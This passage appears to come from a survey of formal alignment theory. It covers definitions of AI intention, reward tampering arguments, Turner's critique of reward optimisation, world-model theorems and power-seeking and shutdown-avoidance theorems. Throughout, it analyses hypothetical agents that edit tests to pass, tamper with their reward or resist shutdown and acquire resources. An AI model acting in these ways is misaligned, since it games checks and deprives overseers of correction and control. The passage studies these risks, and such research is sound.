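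The definition also covers actions done for several reasons. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, none of which would be enough on its own to make her give. An outcome counts as intended if it belongs to a minimal set of outcomes that, if all guaranteed, would make not giving just as good for her. All three benefits belong to such a set.

Instrumental goals count as intended outcomes on this definition. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, work the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes. If someone guarantees the beans, the robot can skip that step, which shows that it was getting beans for the sake of the coffee. Ward and colleagues prove that a system can intend an outcome only if the outcome's variable lies on a directed path from the decision to a utility, and that any diagram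 with such a path has some model in which a system intends the outcome. The same graphical criterion applies to instrumental control incentives.

The definition so far depends on what the system believes and values, which is hard to find out for a neural network. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second version that uses only behaviour. Let Γ(M) be the policy a system adopts in an environment M. Let M_Y be the same environment, except that a set of outcomes Y is guaranteed to turn out as it would under the system's original policy. The system behaviourally intends Y if

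Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M_Y)

and guaranteeing any smaller set, or guaranteeing Y in fewer circumstances, would not change its policy.

The two versions agree if we assume that the system does as well as possible after every such change to its environment, and that it keeps its original policy only when that policy does strictly better than the alternative. A coding agent that kept editing tests out of habit after someone had guaranteed a pass would violate the second assumption, and the behavioural test would fail to detect that it had been editing them in order to pass.

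By this test, the CoinRun agent that kept heading for the far right did not intend to collect the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places changed its route when the coin was in front of it, so by the same test it did intend to collect the coin.

They also instructed GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana", and told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". The model wrote that it needed to get "monkey" first, hinted at monkeys until the user said the word, and then turned to "banana". So GPT-4 could use an intermediate step as a means. But the instructions had stated the link, so the exchange is little evidence of whether the model would have found it unaided.

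The test works only if the experimenter and the system have the same beliefs about the situation. GPT-4's refusal to repeat a translation after the user added a sentence shows how this can fail. The sentence may have made the model recognise what the text was about, or it may have changed how the model weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. In the second case, the naive conclusion about its earlier aim might be right. Checking every smaller set of outcomes is also impractical, so a real test can usually show only whether a particular guarantee changed what the system does.

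### Reward as the outcome to control

In reinforcement learning, the reward comes from some actual process, such as a program that runs tests, a model that grades answers or a person who presses a button. If a system's actions can affect that process, the diagram contains the path

decision → reward process → reward

and so it admits an incentive to control the process. Everitt and colleagues connect this with a hypothesis of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that an advanced AI system would manipulate its objective function or its human overseer to obtain reward. Changing the process that produces the reward is called reward tampering, and researchers have studied it in small trained agents.

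Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would do this. In their main illustration, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the state of the world is, and the agent's reward is the number a camera reads from the box. The agent has to learn from experience what produces its reward. It could conclude that the reward is the number on the box or the number the camera sees. Both explanations fit everything it has observed as long as nothing has come between the camera and the box.

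The argument rests on six assumptions:

1. An advanced agent generates hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does.
2. It probably understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It is unlikely to have a strong built-in bias towards the explanation its designers had in mind.
4. A test to tell the two explanations apart costs little, whichever is true.
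5. If no theoretical argument could rule out some achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably bring it about.
6. An advanced agent can probably beat a less-than-optimal opponent in a game, if winning is possible.

The first and third assumptions imply that the agent takes both explanations seriously. The second and fourth imply that it tests them, for instance by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The reward goes to 1 although the box still shows a lower number, so the agent learns that the reward depends only on the camera's reading. It then has a reason to control the reading instead of improving the world. The fifth assumption implies that some action would secure the reward for the long term, and the sixth implies that people probably could not stop the agent from taking it.

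The final step returns to the argument about resources, since more energy could always make the agent's control of its reward slightly more secure. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarises the conclusion that such an agent would outcompete people for energy and leave them none for growing food.

In a companion essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen says that his argument is about AI capable of taking over the world, and that he does not expect merely human-level AI to pose this danger directly. The fifth assumption also fails for a system with only a few restricted actions, as Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes.

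Cohen's essay also gives deliberately optimistic estimates of how often the assumptions would fail among dangerously advanced agents whose builders did nothing to avoid them. He gives a 40% chance that the second assumption fails for at least 40% of these agents, a 25% chance that the third fails for at least 35%, and a 30% chance that the fourth fails for at least 30%. He puts the chance that every such agent violates at least one assumption at only 10%. This is enough for his argument, since one agent that meets all the assumptions could cause a catastrophe. The estimates give much weaker support to the claim that capable systems in general will tamper with their rewards, because they are consistent with many systems not doing so.

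### Whether trained systems pursue reward

Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealised agent that chooses actions for the reward it expects from them. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning generally does not produce such agents. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and, when it must choose between reward and completing the task, reliably chooses reward.

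Turner's argument starts from what reward does during training. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the processes inside the robot that led to that action, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. The robot may later learn that the button affects its training, but training has strengthened its tendency to deal with trash, not a tendency to seek button presses. If it cares about putting trash away, it also has a reason not to press the button itself, because doing so would train it to press buttons and would not put any trash away.

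That last step assumes that an agent wants to keep its goals, and Southan and colleagues deny that rationality requires this. But the same desire could also lead an agent to tamper with the reward process, even if it doesn't care about reward for its own sake. Turner's essay includes the suggestion that the robot might want control of the button to stop anyone else from changing its values.

Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies high reward as strongly as it selects for high reward itself. If the only way to earn reward is to reach a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects as much as earning reward. He therefore rejects the argument, made by some people, that training will produce reward optimizers because it selects for high reward. Theorems that certain learning methods find an optimal policy don't show this either,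 because they rely on conditions that real training does not meet. One such condition is that the agent tries every possible action, but an agent that did so in the real world would soon destroy itself.

Cohen's companion essay answers objections of this sort. Suppose someone keeps giving an agent unfamiliar video games and lets it play each one 50 times. To do well, it has to work out early what earns points in each game, and then do that. Cohen concludes that an agent that earns high reward in many kinds of settings must be able to pursue reward deliberately. Once the agent had found that this works in unfamiliar games, it would at least consider doing the same elsewhere, and would find that it works there too.

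The example shows that a general agent needs to be able to find out what produces reward. But winning and scoring go together in those games, so we can't tell from good play which the agent would choose if it could have only one. Cohen's claim that the strategy would spread to other settings is a prediction about how training generalises, and the example alone can't establish it.

The two sides also disagree about whether people are a good guide to reinforcement learning. Turner points out that most people care about their friends or their dogs more than about the reward signals in their own brains. Cohen replies that people are born with many drives that they did not learn from reward, such as sexual attraction. Turner's argument about the trash robot doesn't depend on the comparison with people.

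Later replies mostly concerned which systems Turner's argument covers. In a note added in 2023, he limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly in response to rewards without using a model to predict the results of actions. These include PPO, which developers have often used to train language models. Commenters objected that other forms of reinforcement learning plan ahead, and that an agent that chooses plans by their predicted reward can fairly be described as aiming for reward. Turner agrees about AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises reward by definition, but doubts that real systems will become more like it as they improve. One commenter argued that either type of method can produce a system that optimises reward or one that does not, which seems the most defensible position.

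Language models also led Turner to give up one of his arguments. He had reasoned that early in training a system has not learned about reward, so it has no reward-seeking thoughts for training to strengthen. But a language model is trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. In 2025 Turner wrote that he considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022, partly for this reason. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer unless developers instruct or train the system to maximise reward.

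Turner distinguishes two kinds of reward hacking by coding agents, only the second of which would count against his view. An agent can exploit a flaw in the task, for example by writing code that returns the expected answers instead of computing them, or it can seek the reward signal for its own sake. He thinks nearly all the cases reported so far are of the first kind. An agent's written reasoning is not enough to tell the two apart, because "to get higher reward" may be loose wording for doing well, or may describe reward as a means to something else.

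An agent can therefore exploit an unintended link without pursuing reward as a final goal. The coding agent that edits tests may want them to pass, or may have learned a habit that used to earn reward. As evidence that the agent is a reward optimizer, Turner would want to see it choose a higher reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time, across many kinds of task, and try to influence the reward signal itself. Ward and colleagues' method suggests a similar experiment, in which researchers guarantee the agent its full reward whatever it does, make sure it knows this, and see whether it still does the task.

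## Whether capable agents must know the causal structure of their environment

An objective can reward exploiting a link that the system knows nothing about, as with the recommender that never learned that agitated users click more. AI researchers have long disputed whether a highly capable system could stay ignorant of such links. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that agents could behave intelligently by reacting to what they sense, without learning an explicit representation of it. If he was right, we could infer little from an agent's abilities about which links it knows.

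Roger Conant and Ross Ashby made an early attempt to prove otherwise with their good regulator theorem, published in 1970. People often take it to show that anything that controls a system must in some sense be a model of it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) objects that the theorem shows only that a certain kind of controller follows a rule with no randomness. That rule could be to take the same action in every situation, which requires no knowledge of the situation.

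More recent theorems assume that an agent does well on a large set of tasks, and show what its choices must then reveal about the environment. A world model here means information sufficient to predict what each action does to the environment. An agent can have one without a separate component that stores it.

### Adapting to a changed environment

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) considered an agent that makes a single decision. An experimenter changes the environment by intervening on its variables, for instance by fixing a variable at one value or adding a constant to it. The experimenter can also mix two interventions, applying one with probability q and the other with probability 1 − q. The idealised agent knows which change the experimenter has made and responds with a policy. Its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best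 possible policy.

Richens and Everitt proved that if the agent has no regret under any such mixture, an observer who knows its utility function can work out from its policies alone how all the variables that affect the utility cause one another, and with what probabilities. If the agent has small regret, the observer recovers an approximate model. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may leave out weak causal relationships. They also proved the converse, that anyone with an accurate causal model can work out good policies for the changed environments.

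Ceriscioli and Mohan, in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, give a small example of how choices can reveal probabilities. An agent earns 1 if its guess matches a hidden variable A, which is 0 or 1, and earns nothing otherwise. When another variable, B, is 0, A is 0 with probability 0.7. An observer doesn't know this probability and wants to find it.

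With B fixed at 0, the agent guesses 0. The observer then mixes two interventions, fixing B at 0 with probability q and forcing A to be 1 the rest of the time. The chance that A is 0 is now 0.7q, so the agent should guess 0 as long as

0.7q > 0.5

and switch to guessing 1 when q falls below 5/7. The observer sees only the guesses, but can find the switching point by trying many values of q, and 0.5 divided by 5/7 is 0.7. The same procedure with B fixed at 1 gives a probability of 0.1 that A is 0. Since the two numbers differ, B must affect A.

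The theorem has exceptions where a variable does not affect the best decision. If a variable changes the spread of the utility but not its average, the agent's choices carry no information about that variable. Richens and Everitt show that such cases depend on finely balanced numbers. They also exclude tasks in which one policy is best under every change, because an agent could follow that policy without knowing anything about the environment.

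A much larger restriction is that the agent's decision must not affect anything else that matters to its utility. An image classifier meets this condition because its label doesn't alter the picture. But the condition rules out every instrumental link, including both paths in the coding example. It also rules out Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which actions change the state and the state affects the reward. So the theorem implies that a sufficiently adaptable predictor must know what causes the things it predicts, but it doesn't establish whether an agent must know what its own actions cause.

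The theorem also makes the unrealistic assumption that the agent knows about each change even when it observes none of the variables. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that real agents have to discover a change through their senses, which are part of the same environment.

### When the decision acts on the environment

*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect their environment. In one example, a system controls a sprinkler. It gains utility when the grass is wet and loses utility when it uses the sprinkler. Its decision affects utility through an intermediate variable, the wetness of the grass, which also depends on rain.

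The workshop version of this work, from May 2025, lists nine assumptions. In plain terms, the main ones are these:

- The observer knows every relevant variable, including all common causes, and knows the utility function.
- The utility depends directly on the decision as well as on the environment, as it does when using the sprinkler has a cost.
- No decision is best whatever values the other inputs to the utility take.
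- The agent chooses optimally under every mixture of interventions.
- The observer already knows which variables the decision directly affects, what else affects them, and with what probabilities.

The last assumption matters most for instrumental links. In the sprinkler example, the observer must already know how the sprinkler and the rain wet the grass, and can then learn from the agent's choices how the month affects the rain. A shorter paper, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, has the same restriction, because its algorithm recovers the probabilities for every variable except those that the decision directly affects. For the coding agent, the observer would need to know how the agent's actions affect the tests, and could then recover how the tests affect the result. The agent may well know how its actions affect the tests too, but the proof takes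 that effect as given.

The restriction is weaker for tasks that unfold over time. Ceriscioli and Mohan treat the agent's previous action as an ordinary variable in these tasks, so the observer has to supply only an action's effects within the same time step and can recover its effects on the next time step. This works directly when the environment follows the same rules throughout. A farm can break this condition, because irrigation makes dry soil moister but does almost nothing to soil that rain has already soaked. Two days in the rainy season would suggest that irrigation and soil moisture are unrelated, which is false in the dry season.

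The result removes the restriction that excluded instrumental links, but only for an agent that is optimal under every intervention. No real agent meets this condition, and the workshop version leaves agents with some regret to future work.

### What long goals reveal

Richens and colleagues kept the environment fixed and varied the agent's goals instead. Their environment has a finite number of states. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with some probability P. A world model lists these probabilities for every s, a and s′. They assume the agent always sees the full state, the probabilities never change, at least two actions are available, and every state can be reached from every other.

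The simplest goal is to reach a certain state, either at the next step or eventually. A sequence of n such goals has depth n, and some goals let the agent choose between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine, which requires many steps to all go right, or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, it must compare its chances of success at each.

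An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal of depth up to n,

chance that the agent succeeds ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance.

If the best policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 achieves it at least 72% of the time. Richens and colleagues make no assumption about how the agent works or how it was trained.

The proof relies on either-or goals. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.3, and an observer wants to learn this number from the agent's choices. The observer gives the agent the goal of returning to the button and pressing it ten times, with the door opening either at most r times or more than r times. The agent must commit to one of these results at the start.

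In ten presses, the door opens at most twice with probability 0.38 and at most three times with probability 0.65. An optimal agent therefore bets on "more than r" when r is 0, 1 or 2, and on "at most r" from 3 upwards. An observer who sees the bets change at 3 can infer that each press opens the door with a probability between about 0.26 and 0.36. More presses narrow this range. An imperfect agent may change its bet slightly too early or too late, when the two results are almost equally likely. But it can't bet on a far less likely result without exceeding its failure rate.

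### How accurate the model must be

Let P be the true probability of a transition and P̂ the estimate that the observer recovers from the agent's policy. The theorem gives

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Three cases show what this requires:

| True probability P | Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.1 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 5,001 | 0.5 | 0.014 |
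| 0.01 | 51 | 0.1 | 0.021 |

The agent in the second row may fail half the time when an optimal agent would succeed, yet its policy must contain a far more accurate model than the policy in the first row. This is because its goals are longer, and even partial success at thousands of steps in sequence depends on fairly exact knowledge of each step.

In the third row, the possible error is twice the probability, so an agent could meet the theorem's conditions even if its policy didn't distinguish a link that works one time in a hundred from one that never works. To reduce the possible error to half the probability at the same failure rate, the agent would need to handle goals of depth 881.

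The bound is the same for P = 0.99 as for P = 0.01, so the estimate for a link that works 99% of the time must be at least 0.969. Many unintended links are about this reliable. For example, rewriting a test so that it always passes will almost certainly produce a pass. According to this theorem, the links that an agent of moderate ability can overlook are mostly unreliable. But a link that rarely works could still matter a great deal if its outcome were valuable enough, and the failure rate doesn't reflect this value because it counts only whether the agent achieves its goal.

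Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, and agents with more training data could handle longer goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about failure rates. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, consistent with the bound. This is some evidence that the theorem is relevant to imperfect agents, though a world with 20 fully visible states is much simpler than a software project.

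Given these results, Brooks could still be right that an agent can succeed without an explicit model, but an agent that is competent at enough long goals has learned the information that a model would contain. Richens and colleagues conclude that training such an agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment.

### Agents that look one step ahead

The bound above divides by zero for goals of depth 1, so it gives no information. Richens and colleagues proved a companion theorem to find out whether another method could do better. They considered an optimal myopic agent, which always does as well as possible at goals it must achieve immediately after its first action, and showed that no method can derive useful limits on the transition probabilities from its policy.

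To make an immediate choice, an agent only needs to know how its options rank. If one button opens the door with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.2, the agent should press the first. It should do the same if the second button's probability is 0.8, so an agent that knows which button is better can choose perfectly without knowing either probability.

The theorem shows that myopic agents don't need a world model, but a myopic agent trained on large amounts of text may have learned one anyway. An agent also needs only a ranking of actions to exploit a causal link that takes effect at once. If a single action both edits a test and produces a pass, an agent that looks only one step ahead can learn that this action works best. A myopic agent doesn't need to know about longer chains, in which an early action helps only several steps later.

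### Average performance and hidden states

Real agents often choose at random between actions, do badly at some tasks and see only part of their environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves related theorems for such agents. It assumes only that the agent's regret is low on average over a set of tasks, where regret is the proportion by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible.

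His tasks are also bets. Suppose one bet wins with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. An agent that makes the worse bet 10% of the time wins with probability 0.74 instead of 0.8, for a regret of 0.075. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, an agent can make the worse bet every time with a regret of only about 0.04. Low regret therefore shows that an agent usually picks the better bet when the probabilities are far apart, but shows little about what it picks when they are close.

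If the agent sees the full state, these bets again determine an approximate world model, with an error that is small on average. This result assumes less, but a small average error does not guarantee accuracy about any particular link. A model with an average error of 0.01 over 2,000 transitions could be completely wrong about 20 of them, and those 20 could include the unintended link that a designer is worried about.

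Nayebi further assumes that choosing an action amounts to intervening on the environment. An observer can then recover one kind of causal knowledge from the agent's choices, the probability of each result if the agent takes a given action. But the observer generally can't recover counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. For example, if two medicines each cure half of patients, we can't infer from those rates whether a patient whom the first failed to cure would have recovered with the second. An agent can exploit a link without knowing such counterfactuals, because it needs only each action's probability of success to choose the better one.

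The problem is harder when an agent sees only part of its environment, because different underlying worlds can lead it to make the same choices. Nayebi therefore tests whether the agent can predict what it will observe after a given sequence of actions. A simple bet on an event shows only whether the agent treats it as more or less likely than not. To find the actual probability, the observer offers the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds, and varies those odds. With ten lotteries at evenly spaced odds, the typical error is at most 0.05 if the agent has no regret and at most 0.15 if its average regret is 0.01.

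Agents that do well on such bets must also remember facts that determine whether a link is available. Suppose a coding agent is looking at a failing test, and in one of two possible histories it has already discovered that the test files are read-only. An attempt to edit the test would succeed with probability 0.1 in that history and 0.9 in the other. If the agent's memory is the same in both histories, it has to bet the same way in both, and its average regret over the two will be at least 0.44.

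According to Nayebi, other extensions by Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) and Harwood and colleagues (2026) focus on recovering explicit models in environments the agent can fully observe.

### Links outside the theorems

An agent may know exactly how an environment changes from one step to the next without knowing the causal order of events within a step. Richens and colleagues give the example of a state with two variables, X and Y. The same transition probabilities usually fit both "X causes Y" and "Y causes X", so an agent can pursue any goal in that environment without knowing which is true. It needs to know the causal direction only when someone changes the environment itself.

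This gap matters less than it might seem for instrumental links, which begin with an action. In the barometer example, an agent's world model would include what the weather does after the agent turns the needle, which is enough to show that turning it is useless.

Leaving out permanent changes is a more serious omission. The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other, and Nayebi makes the same assumption for fully observed environments. An environment in which someone can permanently shut the agent down violates this assumption, because no action leads back from being switched off. The proof depends on the assumption because it has the agent return to the same state repeatedly to repeat an action.

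The theorem therefore can't settle whether a capable agent must know what leads to its shutdown, although self-preservation is one of the main examples in the literature on instrumental goals. An agent could still learn this without experiencing it, just as people know that a fall from a cliff would kill them. A language model, for example, can read about how people switch off computers. Nayebi's theorems for partly hidden environments do not make the assumption, so an observer could in principle ask an agent to bet on whether some sequence of actions would end in shutdown. The agent would then need to know the answer to achieve low regret, but only because the test included that bet.

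As Nayebi notes, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test. The theorem of Richens and colleagues assumes that the agent is competent at n either-or goals for each transition, and those goals include deliberately carrying out the action in question. To apply the theorem to the link between editing a test and getting a pass, we would need an agent that is good at goals that involve editing tests and predicting the result. An agent can be excellent at repairing code without being good at those goals.

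Ordinary tasks can still require knowledge of an unintended link if it works much better than the intended route. Regret compares the agent with the best possible policy for the measured goal, which may use links the designers did not want. Suppose a coding agent can pass the tests 95% of the time by editing them and 60% of the time by repairing the code. If it only repairs the code, its failure rate measured against the best policy is at least about 0.37. An agent with a lower failure rate must sometimes be doing something other than repairing the code. If repair works 93% of the time, an agent that never considers editing the tests can have a failure rate as low as 0.02, so we can infer almost nothing from its success about whether it knows that editing them would work.

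### Having a model and using it

A policy could choose its actions by looking them up in an enormous table that lists the best action for every goal and every history. This policy would meet the conditions of the 2025 theorem, and an observer could recover an accurate world model from it, even though looking up an action involves no prediction or planning.

The Alignment Forum post makes a similar criticism of the 2024 theorem, comparing it with the theorem that anyone whose bets satisfy certain axioms behaves as if they were maximising a utility function. An observer can construct the function from the bets, but the person making them may have no such function in their head. The post argues that "world model" is a misleading name for something an observer reconstructs from behaviour, because it suggests a part of the agent that the agent consults. Richens and colleagues accept the same limit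 on their own result, which they say proves that the policy encodes a world model but not that the agent uses the model to plan.

No actual agent could store a table that large, so if a system handles a huge variety of goals, its computation probably uses regularities in its environment. This argument relies on limited storage, not on the theorems. Evidence about a system's internal workings has to come from examining them, and researchers have reported signs of planning in some networks trained without an explicit model.

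For links that the theorem's goals already cover, the difference between planning with a model and using a table hardly matters, because the agent's choices reflect the link either way. It matters when a new link appears, such as when a developer gives a coding agent a new tool. An agent that plans with a model can add the tool to the model and work out what it makes possible, but an agent that uses a table has no entry for the tool.

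Richens and colleagues also describe a variation in which the same procedure recovers an agent's beliefs, including false ones. This variation assumes what the original theorem set out to prove, that the agent has a world model. It also assumes that the agent chooses nearly optimally according to that model, which may not match the real environment. The recovered model could reveal that an agent expects a link to work when it doesn't, like the coding models that Gui observed searching for answers that were not there.

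Poor performance does not prove ignorance either, because an agent may have learned how its environment works and still make mistakes in planning. Richens and colleagues' method could then miss what the agent knows. Measurements also show gaps between what language-model agents know and what they do.

Even if an agent knows a causal link perfectly, it may not use it. The agents in the 2025 theorem pursue whatever goal they are given. A coding agent that could edit tests expertly when told to would satisfy the theorem's conditions for that link, even if it never edited tests without being told to.

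## Theorems on means that serve many goals

A causal influence diagram can show whether an agent could have a reason to use a link, but only if the analyst knows the agent's objective. Since 2016, researchers have also proved theorems for cases in which nobody knows the objective, about which actions would be best under most of the objectives the agent might have. The informal convergence argument claims that surviving and acquiring resources are among these actions, and the theorems give conditions under which they are.

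In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model a universe made up of regions. Their agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and tries to maximize the total. Suppose it doesn't care what happens in one region, can get more resources out of that region than it puts in, and could use the surplus to achieve more elsewhere than it otherwise could. Then every optimal strategy takes resources from that region. If the agent does care about the region, the result still holds as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

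This result depends heavily on what the agent values. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, points out that designers could give a high weight to the region where people live, and the agent would then prefer to move resources into it. The theorems don't show how many goals would leave people out, though later work tried to count goals.

### The shutdown example

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) use Markov decision processes, fixing how actions change the state of the environment and letting the rewards vary. In a small example that illustrates their argument, an agent can either shut down permanently or go to a hub, from which it can move to end state A or end state B and stay there. At every step, the agent collects the reward of the state it is in, even after shutdown. Since we don't know the rewards, we draw each one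 independently from the same continuous distribution.

The agent discounts future rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so a reward that arrives one step later counts γ times as much. If γ is very close to 1, the single step at the hub hardly matters, and the agent compares the three states in which it could stay. It avoids shutdown unless shutdown has the highest reward. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for two thirds of draws. With nine end states besides shutdown, it is optimal for nine tenths of draws, and with k such states, for k/(k + 1).

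This result requires a patient agent. A myopic agent compares only the hub with the shutdown state, so it avoids shutdown in half of the draws, no matter how many end states lie beyond the hub.

### Power as average attainable value

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a reward function R, let V(s) be the most discounted reward that the agent can collect from state s onwards. The power of s is

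(1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V(s) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't change. The factor in front keeps the number from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If every reward in the example is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The hub has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. Going to the hub therefore seeks power relative to shutting down.

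A more powerful option can be optimal for fewer reward functions than a less powerful one. In another environment that Turner and colleagues describe, one route leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The more powerful state can lead to every worthwhile end state that the other can, but for two thirds of the reward functions drawn, going through it is a detour and the less powerful route is optimal.

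### What "most reward functions" means

The power of a state also depends on which rewards we average over. If only shutdown ever earned a reward, the shutdown state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore look for comparisons that hold for "most" reward functions. They define this by considering every way of reassigning a reward function's rewards to the states. An action is better for "most" reward functions if, whichever function we start from, at least as many reassignments favour the action as count against it.

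Suppose the three lasting states have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, in some order. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of the six possible assignments. Avoiding shutdown is optimal in the other four, so we get two thirds again, this time without using probabilities.

The proof pairs each reward assignment that favours shutdown with one that favours avoiding it. Whenever shutdown has the highest reward, swapping that reward with end state A's makes avoiding shutdown optimal. Different assignments remain different after the swap, so at least as many favour avoidance as favour shutdown. Assignments that give end state B the highest reward also favour avoidance, so avoidance is optimal for more assignments than shutdown is. Under some further conditions, the same pairing works whenever the options that follow one action include a relabelled copy of the options that follow another.

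Turner and colleagues prove that when an agent maximises its average reward over time, optimal policies tend not to end up in any particular state where the agent could stay, provided that it could stay somewhere else instead. In their Pac-Man example, the game ends in a state that never changes if a ghost catches the player, while a surviving player can reach thousands of other lasting patterns of play. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid immediate death, even though most of them don't resemble the game's own score.

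These theorems are about broad means such as staying switched on. Editing a test doesn't obviously give a coding agent more possible end states than repairing the code does, so the theorems provide no particular reason to expect the agent to edit the test.

### When the draws are not symmetric

The two-thirds figure relies on treating shutdown like any other state. Suppose the reward for each end state is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, but designers who want a system that people can switch off add 0.5 to the reward for shutdown. Or suppose they reward finished work and give shutdown 0.5 less. The rewards for different end states might also depend on the same thing, so that they are always equal. For a very patient agent, avoiding shutdown is then optimal with these probabilities:

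| How the rewards are drawn | Two end states | Nine end states |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, from one distribution | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| With 0.5 added to shutdown | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| With 0.5 taken from shutdown | 0.96 | above 0.99 |
| With one reward shared by all end states | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If designers add 0.5 to the reward for shutdown, the probability that some end state has a higher reward than shutdown cannot exceed 0.50, however many end states there are, because half of the time the reward for shutdown is higher than any end state's could be.

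The theorem is still true in that case. With two end states, the bonus could go to any of the three lasting states. Avoiding shutdown is optimal with probability 0.90 if the bonus goes to A or B, and 0.21 if it goes to shutdown. Two of the three arrangements, and so "most" of them, favour avoidance, but the designers chose the third. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some arrangements may be likelier than others in practice. They also note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

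### Agents that do not optimise

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent follows an optimal policy. Its theorem requires only that changing some parameter, such as the agent's goal, can redirect the agent from one set of outcomes to a larger set. In one example, the parameter is a whole number from 1 to 6, and the decision-maker chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. It chooses B for five of the six numbers, even though it isn't maximising anything. A decision-maker that always chooses A can't be redirected, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

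This condition is very weak. In the shutdown example, a patient agent that sought the *lowest* reward would also avoid shutdown in two thirds of draws, because shutdown has the lowest of the three rewards in only a third of them. The tendency comes from the number of places where the agent could end up and from having a goal that selects among them, so it doesn't require the agent to be good at getting reward.

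Capability also affects which states an agent can reach. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which going left leads to two end states that are easy to find. Going right leads to three, but nearly every action there leads to the same one, and each of the other two requires one particular action out of an enormous number. An optimal agent has more options on the right, but an agent that learns by trying actions at random has more on the left in practice, because it will almost certainly never find the two states that are hard to reach. The means that serve most of an agent's possible goals can therefore change as it becomes more capable.

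### Trained agents

All these theorems count every way of reassigning the rewards, including ways that training would have ruled out. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address this by looking for changes to the reward function that leave the rewards in the training data unchanged.

Suppose developers train a warehouse robot and never shut it down during training. Many reward functions fit the training data equally well but assign different rewards to shutdown and to places the robot never visited. If one of these functions makes shutdown the best option, swapping its reward for shutdown with its reward for an unvisited place the robot could keep returning to produces another function that fits the data equally well. In Krakovna and Kramar's model, the robot can collect the shutdown reward only once but the other reward repeatedly,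 so after the swap a sufficiently patient robot avoids shutdown.

The result gives some reason to expect that a trained agent will avoid shutdown in a new situation, which is closer to what developers need to know. But the swap leaves the training rewards unchanged only if training never covered the states involved. The result also assumes that the agent acts on some reward function, and Turner later argued that reinforcement learning generally doesn't produce agents that pursue reward. An agent could still have goals of another kind, but the counting argument would then have to be about those goals.

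### Ranking options without knowing the goal

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what agents with randomly drawn desires would choose. He finds that they are biased towards some choices, meaning only that those choices are more likely than they would otherwise be. Thorstad summarises the biases as favouring keeping options open, keeping one's current desires and leaving less of the future to chance. They do not include a general bias towards gaining power over people. Disempowering people might even close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

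Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis. He objects that the earlier theorems assume particular kinds of goals and environments, such as the goal of maximising a sum of discounted rewards. He models an agent that maximises expected utility over final outcomes, and assumes very little about its goals: we have no reason to expect it to favour one outcome over another, we can't rule out any utility function, and it isn't indifferent to everything. He counts an option as giving the agent more power if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probabilities for those outcomes.

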